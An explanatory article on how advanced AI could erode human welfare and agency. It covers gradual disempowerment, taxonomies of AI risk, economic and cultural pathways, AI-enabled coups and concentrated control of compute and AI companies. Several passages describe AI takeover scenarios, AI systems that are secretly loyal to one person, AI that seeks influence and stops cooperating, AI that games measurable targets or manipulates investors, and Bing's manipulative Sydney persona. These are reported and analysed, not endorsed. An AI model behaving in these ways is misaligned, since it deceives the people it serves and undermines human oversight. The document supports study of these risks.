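# How advanced AI could erode human welfare and agency: the main pathways and how they interact

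## What it means for AI to erode welfare and agency, and how the pathways are sorted

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could leave people worse off, or with less say over their own lives, without any accident, war or machine revolt. Employers might stop needing most workers. AI-generated text and video might crowd out reliable information. People might hand so many decisions to software that they lose the skill to make them. Governments might lose the ability, or the reason, to look after their citizens, and the few who own the best systems might end up controlling much of the rest of society. These worries are best known as gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) developed the idea under that name. Most earlier work on catastrophic AI risk dealt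 with people using AI as a weapon or a system abruptly escaping its developers' control.

### Welfare, agency and influence

Welfare means how well people's lives go: their health, income, security and relationships. Agency means people's capacity to form their own judgements and act on them effectively, alone or together. The two usually rise and fall together, since money and health give a person more options, but a person can have one without much of the other. An old man in a very good care home may eat well, sleep well and have company, while his daughter pays the bills and picks his doctor, and the staff decide when he gets up and who visits. A woman who runs a failing shop may make all the decisions herself and still be unable to pay the rent.

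The difference is harder to measure than it looks. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical paper on how AI advice can cause people to lose control, compares several existing measures of power. One of them, called POWER, is the best result someone could reach from their current position, averaged over many possible goals. The paper objects that this confuses control with luck, because a person who receives large rewards whatever they do scores highly despite controlling nothing. A rival measure, called empowerment, is how much a person's actions can change the future, in bits of information. If the old man's Tuesday will be the same whatever he does, he has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If he can reliably bring about any one of four different Tuesdays, he has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. This measure correctly captures his lack of control in the care home, but it also assigns 2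 bits to a choice between four colours of curtain, even if he cares nothing about curtains. A useful notion of agency therefore requires control over things the person values.

Influence is the difference that people's choices and cooperation make to a larger system such as a market or a state. It need not be deliberate. A nurse who never votes or strikes still has some, because the hospital cannot keep its wards open without people like her. Pratto (2020) treats power as the possibility of meeting one's goals, which depends on both the person's capacity and what their surroundings allow. Someone can therefore lose power while keeping all their abilities, as the nurse would if the hospital bought a machine that does her job.

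Delegating a decision is not in itself a loss. A patient who lets a surgeon operate, for example, can still change surgeons. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, finds that deferring to one is not inherently wrong but becomes a problem when it leaves a person with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, propose a similar test for whole societies. Meaningful agency requires that people can, through their institutions, shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangement. They do not have to supervise every action or understand every component.

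However, agency may itself be part of a good life, in which case the old man is worse off than his medical chart suggests. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), describes a future in which people are safe and materially comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose because machines do every meaningful thing better. Anyone who counts purpose as part of welfare will see fewer cases in which people lose agency without losing welfare. The distinction is still worth keeping because income and health statistics would miss this kind of harm.

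### Sudden and gradual, relative and absolute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The definition doesn't specify how quickly this happens. In the sudden version, often called an AI takeover, a very capable system acts against its makers and quickly wins. In the gradual version, AI systems acquire more and more economic, cultural and governmental influence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now lists the gradual version alongside the sudden one. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes much the same distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" risk.

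Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares sudden and gradual loss of control along seven dimensions. They differ most in the number of agents involved and the shape of the causal chain. In sudden loss, one competent AI agent causes the catastrophe, and the path from its plan to the outcome is fairly direct. Gradual loss is unintended, involves many agents and comes about through feedback and accumulated weakness. Chin's historical parallel for sudden loss is the Chilean coup of September 1973, when the military overthrew an elected government that had gained votes only six months before. The parallel for gradual loss is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms erased almost $1 trillion from US share prices and the market rebounded, all in under half an hour.

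The second parallel is weak because nobody lost any autonomy when automated trading failed, and the damage reversed itself. Chin chose it because automated trading took years to spread before it failed in minutes, which is a fair reason. But the parallel also assumes that slow erosion ends in a sudden break. Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions drifting without such a break, so there may never be a day on which anyone could say that control had been lost. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both kinds of gradual scenario count only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out how people would resist.

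How quickly people lose control is also separate from who or what causes the loss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that applies safety engineering to AI, borrows a distinction between active loss, in which an AI system works against human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. People can also lose agency without anyone losing control of an AI. If a firm replaces its whole staff with software that works as intended, the firm still controls the software, but the staff have less say.

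How bad a loss is depends partly on whether people can undo it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish H, how much effective influence people have at a given moment on a scale from 0 to 1, from Q, the probability that they keep meaningful agency or eventually regain it once some hazardous process is under way. Neither has an agreed unit, so the symbols only distinguish the two ideas and don't measure them. When H is low but Q is high, people have little influence now but will probably regain it. Writers on gradual disempowerment worry about the opposite case, in which people vote, shop and strike much as before while the means of correcting course disappear.

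Kulveit and colleagues also divide the outcomes by what people have left. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, perhaps through shares, state transfers or a basic income, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a society that is very rich on paper. The first could turn into the second. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy grows tenfold while the share people control falls from all of it to a fifth. People then have twice as much to spend as before (10 × 0.2 = 2), but they no longer control four-fifths of economic activity. If AI firms also bid for land and energy, so that housing, food and heat cost four times as much relative to everything else, the doubled income buys only half as much of them as before.

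Relative disempowerment is therefore a large-scale loss of agency that leaves welfare intact, as in the care home, while absolute disempowerment is a loss of both. People disagree about whether relative disempowerment is a harm. Pratto defines power in absolute terms, so a falling share of power would not count as a loss for people who could still reach their goals. Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's standard of living falls, because humanity could no longer choose how most resources are used.

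### Three ways of sorting the risks

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, sort mainly by the type of damage. They list eight hazards that could contribute to an existential risk, meaning one that permanently curtails humanity's long-term potential. Three of the eight concern slow erosion:

- Enfeeblement happens when people delegate so many important functions to machines that know-how decays and humanity can no longer govern itself.
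- Eroded epistemics is a decline in collective rationality under a flood of misinformation or very persuasive AI.
- Value lock-in happens when technology perpetuates the values of one powerful group, or when groups get stuck in a bad equilibrium that resists attempts to leave it.

The list shows clearly what people could lose, but it explains the causes less well. It also mixes levels, since eroded epistemics describes a society while deception, another of the eight entries, describes the behaviour of a single AI system. The entry on enfeeblement combines loss of skill with loss of economic role. In the longer version, organisations cede control to AI to keep up with competitors, workers become economically irrelevant, and displaced people find it hard to get back into work, so people have little reason to learn anything. But the two harms can occur separately, and they have different causes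 and need different remedies. A radiologist can get worse at spotting tumours while keeping her job, and a translator can lose his income while translating as well as ever.

Hendrycks and Mazeika list enfeeblement as one of eight risks, but they also give a reason to take it more seriously than that suggests. They write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. The formula is notional, but a population that has forgotten how to do things is less able to cope, which raises every other risk.

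Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort by accountability instead. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they intended it. They borrow the method from safety engineers, who build a tree of yes-or-no conditions so that the branches cover every possible failure. The six resulting types are harms for which no single institution is primarily responsible, effects bigger than a technology's makers expected, effects worse than they expected, wilful indifference, weaponisation by criminals, and weaponisation by states. Critch and Russell acknowledge that covering every risk does not in itself make a classification useful, since sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover them all. They argue that their tree is useful because it draws attention to harms without a culprit.

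Their main illustration is a story called "The Production Web". Companies buy software to help managers, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their job. Firms that insist on human workers fall behind and close. Living standards rise in almost every country, and many of those who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Then the automated firms begin to trade mostly with one another, until mining, construction, freight and manufacturing form a self-sufficient loop. By the time people agree that the loop no longer benefits them, they depend on it for food and water and cannot switch it off. Nobody in the story intends harm, and each step benefits whoever takes it. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely this outcome is, and it assumes that regulators fail throughout. It illustrates how blaming a bad actor or fixing a faulty system might do nothing to solve the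 problem.

Sorting by blame, though, separates related harms and groups different ones together. In one *TASRA* story, an email assistant gradually teaches its users to distrust their friends, and in another, governments come to depend on a negotiation tool for their foreign affairs. Both fall under "worse than expected", although the first damages personal relationships and the second damages the capacity of the state. The flash crash and the end of humanity also share a type.

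MIT's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of the three efforts. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, with 1,506 of them (87%) placed in 24 subdomains under seven headings. Most of the rest lacked enough detail to be placed or did not describe a risk. The average framework covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Only 7% of frameworks dealt with harms that arise from interactions between many AI systems, which are similar to the harms in the Production Web.

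Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) now reports a survey of 272 experts on likelihood and severity across the same 24 subdomains. The missing interactions matter most for slow erosion. The Production Web would fall into at least four subdomains, including competitive dynamics and the devaluation of human effort, but the repository would not record that one led to the next. The categories also have no obvious place for a government that keeps up with the technology but stops caring about its citizens, because "governance failure" in the repository means that rules and oversight fail to keep pace with AI.

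### Five pathways

A pathway is a chain of causes by which the spread of AI reduces people's welfare or agency. Five pathways cover most of what these writers fear. Sorting by pathway keeps each harm together with its cause and lets us ask whether one pathway contributes to another.

| Pathway | What people lose | Who loses it | The step that does the damage | What would count as a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
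| Economic obsolescence | Wages, and the bargaining power that comes with being hard to replace | Workers, and households that live on pay | Employers give existing tasks to AI, and new tasks go to AI as well | The part of national income paid for work falls for years while output grows, and displaced workers find no comparable jobs |
| Degraded information and culture | Shared facts, and a culture that people shape for one another | Readers, voters, artists | Cheap or persuasive AI output displaces first-hand reporting and human work | People get worse at telling true from false, or original sources shrink |
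| Loss of judgement and skill | The ability to decide and to work unaided | Individual users, then whole professions | People hand over a task and stop practising it | Performance without AI drops below what it was before people used AI |
| Weakened governance | A state able and willing to serve its citizens | Citizens, above all those who rely on public services | Officials pass decisions to systems they cannot check, or the state no longer needs its citizens' taxes and work | Officials cannot explain or reverse decisions; services or rights shrink as revenue comes to depend less on citizens |
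| Power concentration | Checks on what a few people or organisations can do | Everyone outside the group | AI does work that once required many people to cooperate | Courts, parliaments or competitors can no longer overrule whoever controls the leading systems |

No single sign is enough to show that AI is eroding welfare or agency, because the labour share can fall and governments can cut services for reasons unrelated to AI. A sign is useful evidence when it appears together with the adjacent step in the pathway.

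Grey and Segerie have a similar list of five: epistemic erosion, power concentration, mass unemployment, value lock-in and enfeeblement. The table leaves out lock-in because it is an outcome, a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer change, and any of the table's five pathways might lead to it. The table includes weakened governance instead, because a state can fail its citizens even without a monopolist or dictator.

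Power concentration differs from the other four pathways in that someone always gains from it. If one ruler commanded an army of obedient machines, humanity as a whole would still control its future, but nearly everyone would have no say in it. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that their single number for human agency doesn't show how influence is distributed among people, and the same is true of any claim about what "humanity" controls.

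Writers who accept that all five pathways are possible disagree about which matter most. Some argue that people have influence mainly because economies and states need their work and cooperation, so they would lose that influence if they were no longer needed. Others think the main danger is that a small group will deliberately use AI to seize power and keep it. A third group expects law, ownership of capital and AI systems loyal to their users to protect people even in an economy that hardly needs their labour.

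## The view that people have influence because they are needed

Kulveit and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in January 2025. A shorter version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), followed in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences in AI. Both versions argue from economics, political history and the study of how ideas spread, and report no experiments, so their conclusion depends on whether the steps in the argument are sound.

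### The six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees it. Kulveit and colleagues call this fit "alignment", a word that AI researchers mostly use for software that does what its developer or user wants.
2. People maintain the fit through explicit control, the influence they exert on purpose, and through implicit control, the influence they have because a system can't run without their work and thought.
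3. If a system comes to rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and its results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may chase the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so a drift in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the end perhaps the ability to keep themselves alive.

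A customer who boycotts a coffee brand because it mistreats farmers is using explicit control. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas have implicit control over the economy without meaning to, because firms have to pay them to get their labour and make what they like to get their money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that household spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and that about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. If machines grew, shipped and served the coffee, the barista could no longer threaten to quit, and she would have no wage to spend.

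Kulveit and colleagues make the third claim in a weaker and a stronger form. In the list, they write that results "might" drift. In their summary, they write that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests "only because" they needed human participation. Almost anyone can accept the weaker form, but the frightening conclusions need something close to the stronger one, which rules out every other reason an institution might have for treating people well. They also remark that implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. That is a fair point, but it also means that nobody has observed what happens when that control is lost.

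In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks the argument is if anything too mild, doubts that the word "broadly" belongs in the first claim, because many dictators have ruled badly while depending on their subjects for work and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree. They acknowledge that states have seized property and committed genocide while still relying on people, and argue only that such regimes eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic needs. On their account, then, being needed secures people a minimum standard of living, and history suggests that this minimum is low.

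### The economy

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people in nearly all mental work, including any new tasks that appear. They give four reasons why firms would adopt it even if nobody wanted people to lose influence.

Their account begins with competition. If AI learns to choose investments and suppliers better and faster than managers, a firm whose managers insist on checking every decision will lose business to a firm whose managers don't. Competition therefore pushes firms to give AI authority as well as tasks. A firm can also copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night, whereas each human accountant needs years of training. Investors will therefore prefer businesses that can grow by copying AI.

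Labour rules and taxes also favour AI over human workers. An employer who hires a clerk has to pay the minimum wage, meet safety standards and contribute to social security, and the clerk pays income tax. Few comparable costs apply to software. This is the easiest of the four pressures to change, because a parliament could tax AI revenue more and human work less. Mowshowitz likes that idea but wonders how a tax office would distinguish AI revenue from human work once most people earn their money by doing what an AI tells them to.

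The fourth reason is that people stop investing in human skills before AI can replace them. A student who expects software to translate contracts in ten years won't spend five years learning to do it, and law firms won't pay to train her. The resulting shortage of translators gives the firms another reason to buy the software. Beliefs about AI can thus change its effects, just as depositors who wrongly fear a bank's collapse can cause it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues ignore this, which is too sweeping because they discuss falling investment in skills. But they consider only expectations that speed up the change. The same expectations might instead lead the student to train as a nurse, or to vote for a party that promises to protect translators.

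At first, none of this would feel like a loss. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, describes early adopters doing well, with a financial firm's AI traders beating the human ones and politicians with AI advisers winning elections. Later in this scenario, a company board overrules its AI and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained that such a board would struggle to take the work back, both because nothing else may do the job comparably well and because people may be unsure how things are going.

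Workers may also lose ground before any AI acts alone. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will first have to compete with teams made up of a person and an AI assistant. If those teams work faster but their output no longer reflects what people value, important work could drift from those values even while people still hold every job. This drift is a conjecture, not one of the study's findings, but researchers could test it by comparing the output of such teams with that of people working without AI.

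### Culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and art much as biologists treat genes, as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant has needed people to carry it, which has limited how much damage it could do. Recipes and money spread partly because they helped the people who used them. Harmful creeds also spread, sometimes for centuries, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them.

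AI could remove that limit because it can write, recommend and read. An ideology that wrecked human lives might keep circulating among AI systems. Even if people remained the audience, AI could test variations on a conspiracy theory far faster than people could learn to resist them. The public took years to become wary of spam and propaganda bots. Kulveit and colleagues add that human culture could flourish and still matter less. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the modern states around them.

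Kulveit and colleagues' main example of an idea that spreads through machines is "Sydney", a persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. It was moody, defensive about its identity and sometimes manipulative. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting are now enough to make Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behave like Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm has been small.

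Sydney shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another without anyone planning it. It is weaker evidence that ideas can now spread without people, because human users shared the screenshots, which they found funny or alarming, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to stop the persona from emerging. A pattern that spread among AI systems while people ignored it would be a clearer case.

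Tom Davidson, a critic of the wider argument, calls the point about human hosts a great one in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He agrees that ideas would no longer die out because they make people unproductive. But he thinks people could still restrain culture as its customers if they have money. He expects that those who fall for addictive or destructive material will visibly do badly, and that others will copy the people who are thriving. This correction has to outpace the spread of new material. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would, and neither side offers a measurement.

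*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and makes culture the starting point of the whole process. It argues that culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state, so a distorted culture would distort both. As proof that this has begun, the paper claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election results, but it cites only a 2014 work, which is far too little support for such a large claim.

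Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to states. Governments have needed their citizens' taxes, service as soldiers and officials, and everyday willingness to obey the law, and this need helped bring about public schooling and the vote. A government that raised its revenue from AI companies and used AI for policing and administration would need citizens less. It might keep holding elections but care less about the results. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, similarly tend to be less answerable to the people they don't tax.

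### Earlier versions of the argument

The worry is older than the term "gradual disempowerment". Kulveit and colleagues trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 list of existential risks included the slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values through evolution. Most of the argument comes from two later essays.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. People can use trial and error to find out which message persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so it will widen the gap between what people can measure and what they care about.

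Policing is one of Christiano's examples. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them, so the police record 600. If officers prevent 100 burglaries, the figure falls to 540. If they instead make the reporting form so tedious that only half of victims complete it, the figure falls to 500 and nobody is any safer. A system that searches for whatever lowers the recorded number will choose the tedious form. A human police chief might do this too, but she would have fewer such methods to try and might be ashamed to use some of them. Christiano expects something similar to happen to investors. Their shares would become ever more valuable while their advisers manipulated them into believing that their money was having an effect on the world.

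People would notice the early failures and choose better measures. Eventually, correcting these failures would become too complicated for people, and they would automate that work too, using another measure. Christiano calls the result "going out with a whimper". He also warns in the same essay that training might produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and suddenly stop cooperating.

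Both dangers assume that developers fail to make AI that tries to do what its operators want. In the comments on the essay, Christiano wrote that he mostly expected people to avoid the catastrophe, and that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker, perhaps lasting only a year or so before an outright takeover. "Gradual" in this literature can therefore mean a short time. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that this intermediate state would not last. If the AI were fairly well aligned, people would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, but if they had already lost the power to do that, they would eventually lose nearly everything.

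Kulveit and colleagues avoid part of Shulman's objection because their argument is meant to hold even when each AI does what its owner wants. The same is true of Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which introduced the "production web" of automated firms that later appeared in *TASRA*. Critch tells the story three times, and humanity dies out each time. AI replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and countries with loose rules attract the automated firms and boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or decline.

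Critch argues that it hardly matters who carries out which step. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and he catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but they all still arrive. Similarly, fixing one company or one AI system would change little as long as competition kept rewarding whoever automated next. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve the individual systems.

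The three stories explain the idea well, but their agreement isn't evidence for it, since Critch wrote all three endings. He also mentions policy research which found that competition has sometimes raised safety standards instead of lowering them. So competition can push a market strongly in a direction other than the one he fears.

### From being unneeded to being neglected

Pets, children and pensioners live well although hardly anyone needs their work, so being unneeded does not always lead to neglect. The question is whether these cases resemble the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

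Children are the least helpful comparison because most of them will one day work and pay taxes, so a state that funds schools may be investing in future workers. Still, parents also devote themselves to a child who will never be able to earn a living, which shows that affection can motivate care when usefulness can't.

Pensioners are a better test. They have votes, savings and legal claims, and the people still working expect to grow old too. Pensioners keep these protections without working, but the protections depend on other people who have influence, such as the workers who fund pensions and the officials who pay them. If nobody's work were needed, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, with no working population to take their side. Votes, savings and legal claims might still be enough to protect people, and critics of Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on those.

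Pets are cared for by a different and far more capable species, as humans would be if an AI looked after them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, famously said that with luck computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that the comparison with pets is a reason not to want such a future, even with a kind AI. A well-loved dog eats regularly and sees a vet, but its owner decides whether it has puppies and when it dies. Pets therefore show that welfare can survive without usefulness, but they give no reason to expect that agency would.

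Farm animals pose a different problem for the argument, because dairy farmers need their cows and still decide nearly everything about their lives. Slave owners also needed the people they enslaved. Being needed protects someone only if they can refuse to cooperate, as nurses can by striking. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in a fully automated economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they don't understand, but those cattle are needed and lack influence because they can't refuse. A better premise would be that people have influence when they can withhold something others need. AI could then weaken their position either by doing their work or by making it harder for them to refuse.

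"Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview. Once people are no longer needed, he expects goods and services to become much cheaper and better at first, and he thinks people might live in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grows around them. In his view, the danger comes later, when something the economy can't make more of, such as land or energy, becomes scarce again.

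A family could then lose its home while its income rose. Suppose rent takes a tenth of the family's income and doubles every ten years because machines can use the land more and more profitably, while the income doubles every twenty. Rent would take 40% of the income after 40 years and all of it after about 66, although the income would by then have grown tenfold. If the family owned the land, it would pay no rent, but Duvenaud thinks others might come to regard it as "criminally decadent" for a few people to occupy an acre that could support millions of digital minds. Whether the family kept its land would then depend on whether the law continued to protect its title.

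Duvenaud's historical example is the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, yet missed most of the new wealth. As far as he knows, aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became far richer. This suggests that owners can lose their relative position without anyone taking their property. It is much weaker evidence for the darker prediction, since few aristocrats starved and many others gained. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't live off a small share of the machine economy forever.

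He also sees a political difference between a society of workers and one in which everyone lives on a state income. When people create their own wealth, a neighbour's success does not make them poorer. If the total paid out is fixed, every extra pound for one group comes from another, and people have a reason to want their rivals silenced. He concedes that the total might not be fixed, because people could campaign together for a larger one, as pensioners already do, often successfully.

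### How much competition the argument needs

A government or an owner that cares about people can keep supporting them after it stops needing them, as long as it can afford to. The argument must therefore assume that it can't, because rivals who spend less on people will gain enough to push it aside. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 study of how competition shapes states, which expresses this assumption as "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

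The strength of that pressure would depend on how much it costs to support people. Suppose that a comfortable life for everyone takes 10% of output today. If the economy grows a hundredfold and the cost stays the same, it takes 0.1%, and a rival who cuts it gains almost nothing. Automation might well hold down the cost of food, medicine and furniture, but it can't do the same for land or sunlight. The argument therefore depends on Duvenaud's point about scarcity, because supporting people remains a competitive burden only if its cost grows as fast as the machine economy.

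Mowshowitz thinks the argument needs a seventh claim, which Kulveit and colleagues leave unstated: owners who let their AI act on its own will beat owners who insist on approving its decisions. He added it after the economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper by assuming, in Mowshowitz's account, that people would own every AI and therefore control it. Davidson accepts that owners may stop supervising but denies that they would lose the proceeds. An investor can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never look at what it does and still collect the profit. Competition pushes her to give up oversight, but it gives her no obvious reason to give up ownership.

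Davidson also considers the case where the competitors are a few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. To lose control themselves, they would have to compete very fiercely despite warnings from trustworthy AI advisers. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than in a single encounter. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

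Davidson then builds the most convincing opposing scenario he can. It has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of smaller firms adapting AI for particular customers. Many customers prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify the choice. People who object start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this scenario more persuasive than he had expected, though it depends on AI that is slightly unfaithful to its users and on far more competitors than he thinks likely.

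Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments could simply agree to stop. Limits on AI cost money, and the more they cost, the more firms gain by evading them. A country that accepted the limits alone could fall behind countries whose citizens had already lost their say. Jedlička replies by citing the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. That is true of a country that can refuse and remain secure. A country that can't has a real choice only if its rivals refuse too, which is easier to arrange among a handful of governments and companies than among hundreds. But if a handful did agree, they would be protecting their own control, and everyone else could still lose theirs.

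## The view that the main danger is a deliberate seizure of power

Some researchers worry more about a small group seizing power than about a race among hundreds of firms. They expect particular people, or AI systems themselves, to take power deliberately before gradual changes have done much damage. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the AI strategy research institute Forethought, makes the case for worrying about people seizing power.

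### Why a coup takes many people

A president who orders soldiers to shut down parliament needs officers to pass on the order, troops to carry it out and civil servants to keep the country running afterwards. Any of them can refuse. Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A captain who expects no one else to join a plot has a strong reason to stay out of it.

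If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, a ruler might not need anyone's agreement. Suppose a plot requires ten officers, and each has an 80% chance of going along with it, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten go along is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ten copies of one AI system would probably all respond to the same order in the same way, so the plotter would in effect need only one system to comply. If each copy also had an 80% chance of complying, the chance that all ten did would be close to 80%. Real officers influence one another, so the true gap would be smaller.

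The same uniformity could also protect people. If developers train the system to refuse unlawful orders, and the training works, every copy refuses. Much therefore depends on who decides what the AI will obey. Forethought imagines a government that buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival country. The head of state wants the robots to obey him as commander-in-chief, and the generals are in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In some situations the robots would therefore carry out an illegal order, which could enable a coup even if nobody was planning one when the government bought them.

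An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the company's research and few employees remain who might notice. Even without loyal AI in the army or government, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. They would then have much better tools and advice than anyone trying to stop them.

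Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when these could keep the rest of the army from intervening. A coup would therefore require far less automation than the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, so it could happen sooner. Afterwards, strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could dispense with the allies who helped him.

The argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems that existed in April 2025, when the report came out. There has never been a coup without human supporters, so Forethought has to reason from how ordinary coups work. It expects countermeasures to make the risk very low if work on them starts immediately. That seems optimistic, because Forethought also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of those countermeasures while trying to seize power.

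### Who controls the computing power and the companies

Developing and running the most capable AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These percentages are approximate because the data miss some owners. Google alone holds around 25% of the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Epoch AI puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%.

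The companies that develop the leading AI systems often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. All the best-resourced developers together, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's use is growing faster than the world's supply. A chief executive whose company rents its chips depends on suppliers that could cut it off. Google is an exception because it owns chips and also develops leading AI.

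Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to fall because costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security, and the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead of its rivals. The ownership figures show that computing power is already concentrated, but they don't test this prediction because they cover chip owners rather than leading developers.

Control within the companies is also concentrated. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes two special shares. One lets a trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elect a majority of the board. The other gives a holding company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026)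 explains that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity but can do so without losing their say over the second special share. The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who might put profit before safety, but it also stops those investors from restraining the founders. The trust could restrain them through its majority on the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

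Other developers have comparable arrangements. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's board through a special share, and Bracy (2026) objects in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation would keep this control even if it sold its 26% stake. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares. Such structures are common among technology companies, and Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. These arrangements show that a few people could direct a leading developer without outside approval, but they do not show that any of them could or would seize a country.

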